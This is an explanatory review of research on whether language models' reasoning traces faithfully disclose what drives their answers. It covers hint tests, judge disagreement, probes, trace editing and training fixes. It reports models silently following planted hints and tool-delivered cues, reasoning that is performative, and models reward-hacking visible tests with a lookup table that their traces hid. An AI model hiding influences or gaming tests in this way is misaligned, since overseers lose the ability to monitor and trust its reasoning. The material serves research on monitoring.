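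All ten Claude models in the replication still followed hints, though the newer ones followed wrong hints less than the two models in the original study. This corrects a claim in several Anthropic system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) that hint tests no longer worked because recent Claude models hardly ever used the hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, though how rarely is uncertain because the replication used OpenAI's summaries instead of the raw traces.

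### What counts as a mention

Chen and colleagues measured a disclosure rate of 39% for R1, while Young measured 74.8% for a model of the same name. Young's hints were more explicit, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed between the studies. The studies also used different judges, and the choice of judge alone can change the rate a lot.

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%. Sending the traces that matched no pattern to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, put it at 69.7%. The disagreement depended heavily on the hint:

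| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The expected answer in an automated grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the disagreement comes from traces like one in which the model writes that the professor chose B and that it will analyze the chemistry carefully, then concludes that the answer is also B. The pattern list counts this as disclosure because the trace mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents its conclusion as the result of independent analysis. The mention is enough to alert a monitor, but the trace explains the answer poorly, because the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint.

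Changing the judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the patterns and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. A claim that one model is more faithful than another may therefore depend on the judge.

Other researchers' instructions to judges vary just as widely. For the professor hint, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the judge to look for any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) requires the trace to name the cue and state an intention to adapt the answer to it, and the trace fails if the judge is uncertain. The chemistry trace would pass the first test but fail the second.

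Two judges given identical instructions can disagree. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes R1's response to a question about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. R1 repeatedly concluded that doctors should respect her refusal (option C), but it also kept returning to apparently leaked code that marked seeking a legal guardian (option B) as correct. Its reasoning ended on C, but its visible response argued for B without mentioning the code.

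Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had disclosed the hint, because the reasoning referred to the code and the answer contradicted R1's own conclusion. The older Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not, because the reasoning argued against relying on the code. Across R1's transcripts, the older model's verdicts gave a score close to the one Chen and colleagues published, and the newer model's gave a much higher one. Without human labels, it was not possible to tell which judge was right.

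### Silence and concealment

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that contained misleading hints. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their first responses, but when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta calls the difference deliberate omission, though a model that uses a hint without mentioning it may not be hiding it.

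The evidence does not support such a strong claim. The 20.7% covers all the trials, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and did not mention a tag that marked another option as verified. The tag had not changed the answer, so there was no influence to disclose. The follow-up question also encouraged the model to answer yes, as Mehta acknowledges. A model that rereads the prompt can find a hint even if it missed it the first time.

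Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, suggest that a trace can omit the hint without being deceptive. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, and some influences drop out when a trace compresses it into prose. If so, they reason, a model that writes several traces for the same question should sometimes mention the hint.

The researchers generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. From these they estimated the chance that at least one trace in a group of a given size would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 traces and stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra traces made little difference for any of the three models.

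Part of the increase comes simply from sampling more traces. If each trace independently has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of four mentions it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. For 16 traces it is 99%. The result shows that these models can mention a professor's suggestion and don't consistently hide it. But a monitor usually has only the one trace that accompanied the decision, and in this example that trace would omit the hint three times out of four.

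Zaman and Srivastava also ran experiments on the traces, which suggest that a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed. Mentions were rare, so a judge could agree with the labels most of the time by always answering "no". But their findings held when they repeated two of their other tests using only traces with no hint-related words.

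*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) takes the opposing side. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The distinction between concealment and compression is of little help to a doctor who relies on a trace to understand a diagnosis. If an irrelevant detail in the patient's notes changed the diagnosis and the trace does not mention it, the doctor is misled either way. The distinction matters more to people deciding how to train the model, since one that hides influences needs different training from one that merely leaves them out.

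### Asking for disclosure

One possible remedy is to tell the model to report anything that might influence it. Mehta instructed models to check for hints and state whether they would follow them. Mentions of the hints rose from 20.7% to 100% in the main experiment, and to between 85% and 90% in a later one with more types of hint. Telling models only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

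The instruction had drawbacks. In 220 trials with no hint, the models reported one 68.2% of the time. On a question about the largest mammal, for example, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered "the blue whale" but reported as a possible hint that this option stood out as the expected one. In a separate comparison, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Drawing attention to the hints seems to have made the models more likely to follow them.

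The exact rate of false reports is uncertain because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and did not check the results against human judgements. If the search worked the same way in the trials without hints, it could have counted a statement that there were no hints as a report of one. The blue whale example shows that some reports really were false. A monitor learns very little from a disclosure that a model produces whether or not there is anything to disclose.

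### Cues that arrive through tools

In these tests the hint was almost always in the user's message. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and web pages, any of which can influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built FACE-Eval to test whether the source of a cue affects how often the trace mentions it.

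Their questions have no single correct answer. One concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contains evidence of the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. This evidence is either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages or browser history, from which the model has to infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, so comparing the two isolates the effect of delivering it through a tool.

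A trace passes only if it states that the model is tailoring its answer to the preference. For all 15 open-weight models tested, traces passed less often when the cue came through a tool result than through a user message, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also passed less often when the model had to infer the preference. The models are unlikely to have misunderstood the cues. In a separate test, 11 of them had to identify the preference from the material, and each was right more than 80% of the time.

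A low disclosure rate does little harm if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model adopts the preference without stating it, or silent adoption. Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the user's preference and 20 of those 50 traces state it. The disclosure rate is 40%, and silent adoption is 30%. OLMo disclosed little when the cue came through a tool, but it also followed few of those cues, so its silent adoption was low. Across all 15 models, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

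These rates are less certain than those from multiple-choice questions, because an answer can match a user's politics by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. This makes it more likely that the cue influenced the answer, but doesn't prove it in any single case.

The results also complicate METR's objection. The models disclosed less when they had to infer someone's politics from browser history than when they read a summary, although the inference takes more work and might be expected to show up more in the trace. They may be able to make the inference within a forward pass, in which case METR's finding about clues that need a trace would not apply.

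Instructions did not reliably help here either. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. The narrowing was not an improvement in the three Qwen 3.5 models, because it came mainly from the models silently adopting cues in the user's message more often.

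### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and real influences may behave differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning on realistic questions with no added bias, using pairs of questions that should get opposite answers. For example, a model that says yes to "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" should say no to "Is the Danube longer than the Nile?" If it says yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is wrong, and something other than the facts may have determined both answers.

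The paper's 2025 workshop version reported unfaithful answers to 16.3% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for R1. These figures are not comparable with the rates from hint tests, which count only answers that a known influence has changed. A contradiction can also come from an ordinary mistake in one of the two answers, though it would be hard for such mistakes to explain a consistent lean towards yes. Because nobody planted the influence, the contradiction does not show what the trace should have mentioned.

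## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Checking what a trace discloses doesn't show whether the answer depends on the written steps. A trace that leaves out a hint can still be essential to the answer, and a model can write a trace that mentions every influence after it has already settled on its answer by other means. To test dependence separately, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the trace must have contributed something, even though it never mentioned the hint.

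### The path from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes reasoning as a path from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A). Ideally, the prompt shapes the written steps and the steps determine the answer. A model takes a shortcut when something in the prompt affects its answer without passing through the written steps.

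In the ideal case, someone who has already read the trace learns nothing more about the answer by reading the prompt. Conditional mutual information expresses this as a number:

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace alone. The second is the uncertainty that remains after reading both the trace and the prompt. If the difference is close to zero, the trace contains almost everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.

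Suppose a model is given the jacket question many times. Half of the prompts contain an answer key with the number 54, and half contain a faulty key with 56. The model always writes the same correct steps, then gives whatever number is in the key. Someone who reads only the steps has one bit of uncertainty about the answer, because 54 and 56 are equally likely. Reading the prompt as well removes that uncertainty, so I(P;A|C) is one bit. A model that takes its answer from the steps gives 54 every time, so the value is zero.

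A value of zero does not prove that the model used its steps. If every key is 54, as in the backfilled trace, the steps always agree with the key, so the trace predicts the answer perfectly even though the model copied that answer from the key. Only editing the trace would reveal the copying, so Jia and colleagues also require that changing the trace changes the answer. They call this necessity. It is the same property as dependence and is separate from whether the model had to write anything to solve the problem.

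The value can also be above zero when the model has concealed nothing. For example, if a trace reads only "after the first discount, 60", the model has to get the second discount from the question, so a reader would need the prompt as well as the trace to predict the answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested dependence by interfering with traces in four ways:

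- They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model write the rest.

The model had 175 billion parameters, predated reasoning models, and wrote traces averaging four sentences. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct trace multiplies the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers' mistake generator changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the error and got 6%. That figure was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the altered sentence.

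The results varied widely between tasks. The last two columns of the table below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
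| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the school science questions, the model hardly used its trace and could answer nearly all of them without one. On the algebra problems, its answer with the complete trace differed from its answer without one more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model can depend on its trace without benefiting much from it.

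Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, although counting tokens do help GPT-6 Astra. Rewording the trace also made little difference, so this model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most of the tasks.

These tests can overstate or understate how much an answer depends on the written steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that an edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write, which alone could make the model behave oddly. They also point out that models often have several internal routes to the same result. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, a model that has memorised the fact can still answer 12. An unchanged answer shows that the model could do without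 the step, but not that it ignored the step when it was there.

### Reading the answer before the trace reaches it

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the network as the model writes, without changing the trace. They train a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the network's internal activations.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three predictions at each point in a trace. The first came from the probe, and the second came from stopping the model and making it answer immediately. The third came from a monitor, a separate model that saw only the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

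On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, the probe, forced answer and monitor all began close to chance for R1 and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means the text and the internal signal progressed together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

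Boppana and colleagues call the extra text performative. When they asked R1 what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to one option before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

R1's answer can still change after the probe reaches high confidence, though. On a question about printing in Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90%. At the 38th step, the trace turned to how Python 3 differs from Python 2, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping R1 just before that step would have produced the wrong answer, and the researchers might have dismissed the remaining text as theatre.

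Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisation in the text do seem to be meaningful, since they were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was not highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between these changes in the text and shifts in what the probe detected. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe, whereas GPT-OSS's changes of course tended to come before them. The results also changed with the thresholds the researchers chose.

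Much of R1's written reasoning added little to its accuracy, even on hard questions. When the researchers stopped its traces once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this gap in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step they measured how much probability the model's internal state already gave to the correct answer, then checked whether this agreed with the text, meaning that both had reached the answer or neither had. Agreement averaged 61.9% of steps and ranged from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a set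 of knowledge-heavy questions, to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task.

The most common type of mismatch was a step during which the internal signal barely changed. These steps made up 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches the researchers detected. The answer did not depend on much of this text. When the researchers replaced it with other text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

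This is good evidence that models write a lot of text that their answers don't depend on, but weaker evidence that they usually decide first and reason afterwards. Li and colleagues counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, which could happen when a trace lists the options. Some mismatches may therefore come from text that mentioned the answer before the model had settled on it. Only 1.4% of the mismatches came from their detector for answers that locked in at least two steps before the text stated them. That share may be low partly because an answer can lock in only once or so per trace, while idle steps can occur repeatedly.

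### Which steps make a difference

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell from the text which reasoning steps matter and which are idle.

The researchers first measured how much each step mattered. From every point in a trace, they had the model write 50 new continuations and counted how many ended in the original answer. If 26 of 50 did so when started just before a step, and 47 of 50 when started just after it, the step raised the chance of that answer from 52% to 94%. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

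In one trace for a geometry problem, the model made two very similar remarks. The first, about a possible error in its problem setup, made no difference. The second, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, led it to find a sign error and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test, only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its long reasoning mode switched off were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other models to pick out these steps, and even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did better, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps they rated most important were consequential, close to the maximum that noise allowed. In correct solutions, the figure was only 8% to 16%, while a perfect judge could have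 reached about 72%. Consequential steps may be easier to find in wrong solutions because the model writing the solution often introduces the wrong answer in the last line, which a judge can learn to flag.

The 98% of steps that don't count as consequential may still be useful. In the jacket problem, a capable model will almost always write that the first discount leaves 60. Fifty continuations from just before that step would give 54, and so would fifty from just after it, so the step scores zero. The answer may still depend on it, and changing the 60 would show whether it does. Du and colleagues acknowledge, with an example from logic, that a necessary step can have no measured importance. Their method finds where a solution could have gone differently, while editing the trace finds the steps that later ones use.

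With the reasoning mode switched on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But the continuations used to estimate that likelihood each included a written solution, so a high chance of success at the start may only mean that the model can reliably solve the problem in writing.

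Du and colleagues also used the method to study hints. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most of these cases, the suggestion seems to have made the outcome nearly certain, whatever the model went on to write.

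### Arithmetic that takes place in the trace

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024, presented at a conference in 2026). They used short chains of arithmetic, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model had to write out the steps in a fixed format, first finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The prompt included three worked examples of this format.

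The researchers trained a separate probe for each text position, layer and variable. On this two-step problem, the best probe applied to the question alone identified the final answer only about 18% of the time for most of the nine models, compared with about 10% for guessing a single digit at random. Once the model was writing, the probes identified the answer in 93% to 100% of cases, and they usually identified each variable's value a few tokens before it appeared in the text.

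Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test for cause and effect. They ran the model on two problems with different answers, copied part of the network's internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the state from the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying the state from the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent line that contained the values it needed.

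Patching also showed less early commitment than the probes alone would have suggested. The probes could often read the value of B from a model's internal state as it processed the question, with up to 67% accuracy for one model. But replacing that part of the internal state in Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed the B that the model later wrote. The model had started on the sum while reading the question, then did it again in the trace and used the second result.

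Probes can also miss information. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes, which look for simple patterns at a single position. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes did little better than chance on their long traces, and succeeded only with probes that combined many positions. Kudo and colleagues' probes could therefore have missed some knowledge of the answer, though their patching results make it unlikely that this knowledge drove the answer. The larger limitation is that the models solved tiny problems in a prescribed format, and the researchers say that the result might not hold for questions too easy to need a trace.

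### How difficulty may reconcile the results

That exception explains much of the disagreement. A strong model that can solve the jacket problem in one forward pass doesn't need to rely on its written steps, but a weaker model does. If the problem had a dozen awkward discounts, the strong model would also have to use the intermediate results it wrote down.

Most of the evidence fits the idea that models depend more on written steps when a task is harder for them. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended on the steps least in school science and most in algebra, and less in easier addition problems than in harder ones. Boppana and colleagues found performative writing mainly on recall questions. They found less of it in smaller versions of R1, and in the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance even on MMLU. Du and colleagues found that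 responses to hard competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easier school mathematics contained one less often. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reasoning is also more faithful in languages with fewer resources, though the direction of the effect varies between its tests.

The studies also measure different things. A model can settle on an answer after it starts writing but before the text states that answer. For example, it might work out the jacket price as soon as it has written 60, then write five more lines confirming it. Those lines would count as idle in the tests by Li and colleagues, but the answer would still depend on the 60.

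This distinction may help explain a result that difficulty alone doesn't. Li and colleagues compared how much a trace improved accuracy with how well the text and the internal signal agreed. Across 35 combinations of model and task, agreement tended to be lowest where the trace helped most, with a correlation of −0.42. If models wrote idle text only on questions they could answer anyway, we would expect agreement to be highest where the trace helped most. The pattern depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. A model could also need the first part of a trace and keep writing long after it has the answer.

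If difficulty is the main cause, dependence on a given task will fall as models learn to solve it without writing.

### Training a model to use its trace

Developers could train models to rely on a trace instead of waiting for tasks hard enough to require one. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this reliance, because it rewards a correct answer even if the model copied it from the prompt.

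Jia and colleagues tested four changes to this process. The most consistent, CoT Gradient, leaves the model's attempts and rewards unchanged but lets only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the weight update. Training then improves the answer mainly by improving what the model writes before it. Another change, the update mask, stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the software calculates the update.

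In one experiment, a small Gemma 3 model learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often and seldom mentioned them. With CoT Gradient, it mentioned the guess more often and was more accurate when the guess was wrong. The experiment also compared how much the answer shifted when the guess was changed in the prompt and when it was changed in the reasoning trace. Changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect under ordinary training, but under CoT Gradient, changing the trace had at least about as much effect.

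CoT Gradient made cheating visible in a programming task but didn't prevent it. Models had to repair faulty code, and the reward depended only on tests they could see. They learned to pass nearly all of these tests by writing a lookup table, a list of the expected answer for each test input. They passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training, the traces discussed bugs and unusual inputs but almost never mentioned the table. After training with CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared in the trace as well as in the final code.

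Some of this carried over to wrong hints when the model had been trained without hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training had the same accuracy on problems without hints, and they followed wrong hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a wrong hint, its trace reflected the hint around 90% of the time, whereas this rate fell over the course of ordinary training.

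The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a leading reasoning model. The measurements are also uncertain. To check them, Jia and colleagues compared a model that acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases with one that did so in 54.3%. Most of their measures rated the first model as more faithful, as expected, but one measure of dependence rated the second higher. Even a correct ranking would not fully validate a measure of dependence, because acknowledging a hint is a matter of disclosure. Their main measure estimates how sensitive the answer is to very small changes in each token, which may not match the effect of rewriting a step.

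### Whether a trace can explain an answer

Even when an answer depends on a written step, the model may have carried out that step in an unexpected way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes circuit tracing, a method that follows how features inside a network combine to produce its next token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Claude wrote this explanation after answering, so it isn't a reasoning trace, but it shows that a model can give a standard account of a calculation it did differently.

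Anthropic also traced cases in which Claude wrote out its reasoning before answering. For a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the network contained features for the intermediate step that Claude described. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of that calculation. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and wrote steps that would lead there.

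Circuit tracing can thus reveal an invented step that reads well. But it captures only a fraction of the computation, and people needed several hours to interpret the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. To reduce the work, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace only a few informative tokens in each sentence, then compare the structure of the traced computation with that of the written argument. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on four sets of labelled traces. However, the labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so matching them does not prove that the detector has recovered what the model actually did.

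Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation, partly because a transformer processes many things in parallel while the written trace presents one line of argument. They also cite models that correct their errors without saying so. In one example, the trace gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13. A reader who continued with 16 would get a different answer from the model's.

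The silent correction is a serious problem for a reader, because the written 16 did not determine what came next. The argument from parallel processing is less damaging. Parallel computation takes place inside a forward pass, but each token the model writes becomes an input to later passes. If a trace reads "36 + 59 = 95, and twice that is 190", a later pass can use the 95 however the model arrived at it. The trace is then a good record of the intermediate results, which may be enough for someone looking for a mistake or a plan to cheat, even though it is a poor guide to how the model calculated them.

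Barez and colleagues also set a high standard, requiring a faithful trace to be sound, to influence the answer and to include every relevant cause. By that standard, the lucky jacket trace would be unfaithful just because its arithmetic is wrong. But they accept that a trace that only influences the answer is better than one that has no influence on it, and that an incomplete trace can still give useful insight.

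Their argument is strong against treating a fluent trace as an explanation without testing it. But the written steps did determine the answers in the arithmetic that Kudo and colleagues studied, and seem to have done so on many of the harder questions, so the argument doesn't show that traces never explain an answer. The trained judges in the study by Du and colleagues could rarely tell from the text of a correct solution whether its steps had determined the answer. The more reliable tests require editing the trace, rerunning the model or reading its activations.

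## How models check their own reasoning

An answer can depend on every written step and still be wrong because one of the steps is wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes occur independently, a 30-step solution has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of being right throughout. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% increases this to 97%. Developers try to get a similar improvement by adding a checker that rejects bad steps.

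The calculation gives the rate at which all the steps are right. The answer can be right more often than that, because mistakes can cancel, as they did in the lucky jacket trace.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Nobody knows how often models reach correct answers through invalid reasoning in everyday use, because most traces are loose prose that no program can check line by line. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using artificial school math problems from a generator called iGSM, which records how every quantity depends on the others.

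In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. How many organs does a salt marsh have? Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The total is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14, the final answer. A program can check that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity.

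The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels beyond the training range.

| Operations in the problem | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

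The last figure covers 750 traces. The checker could not parse 352 of them. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, as when a trace adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands and both are 21. In 119, a wrong value disappeared when a later step multiplied it by zero, which happens more often in arithmetic with remainders than in ordinary arithmetic. About 6% of the correct answers came with a trace that the checker could parse but that contained a wrong intermediate value from a wrong input. The 31.6% therefore overstates how often a model reached the right answer through errors. But a reader who checked the notation and arithmetic without going back to the problem would have accepted just over half of the invalid traces.

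A trace can also help a model without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces with the first 30% of the sentences scrambled. It never produced a valid trace, yet it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, against 25% for a model trained to answer with no trace. But a model trained on traces from unrelated problems did worse than the no-trace model on problems within the training range, answering 82% correctly against 88%.

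These models are very small, and larger ones may do better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models, contrary to an earlier report that it grows with size.

A reasoning trace that reads smoothly still needs to be checked. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) used a classifier to look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences in the traces of seven models on four benchmarks. The coherence of the traces did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the answers. Comparing neighbouring sentences is a weak test because an argument can be consistent and still start from a wrong premise. For example, a trace that wrongly adds 25% and 10% to get 35% can go on to calculate 35% of 80 without contradicting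 itself.

### From voting to grading each step

The weakest method of checking is to sample several solutions and take the most common answer, ignoring the steps. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If it instead adds the jacket discounts together 60% of the time and answers 52, voting raises the chance of that mistake to 68% as well. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as much as a sound one. Voting also can't check proofs, because they have no short final answer to count.

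In self-critique, a model rereads its solution and revises it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues documented that models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) recounts.

Models often overlook errors in their own text that they can fix in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put the same errors in a model's own text and in text from another source, and measured an average blind spot of 64.5%, with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models therefore had the knowledge to fix the errors but failed to apply it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

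Since 2023, developers have started to train this ability directly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* describes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R, which trains checking and correction with rewards for both the steps and the outcome. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction on complex tasks even without extra training, though methods that consulted outside sources gave steadier gains. Huang's finding no longer holds in general, but it is still a fair warning about models not trained to check their own reasoning.

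Developers can also train a separate model, called an *outcome verifier*, to check solutions. They collect many solutions, label each by whether its final answer is right, and train the verifier to predict the label. The verifier then scores new solutions, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The labels are easy to produce because a program can check the answers, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one.

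A *step verifier*, often called a process reward model, is trained on a judgement of every step. In the lucky trace, the first sentence would be labelled wrong. Puduppully and colleagues cite an early comparison on school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues (2022), which found that training on outcomes and training on steps gave about the same rate of wrong final answers. But training on outcomes left more right answers that rested on wrong steps. A later study by Lightman and colleagues found that training on steps produced better results than training on outcomes alone.

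Labelling steps takes expert time, and it isn't obvious what to label. Many datasets record only the first error in a solution. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that the first error in a proof is often an easily fixed slip of notation, while the error that invalidates the proof comes later. They had experts read every proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones.

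### A model that grades its own proofs

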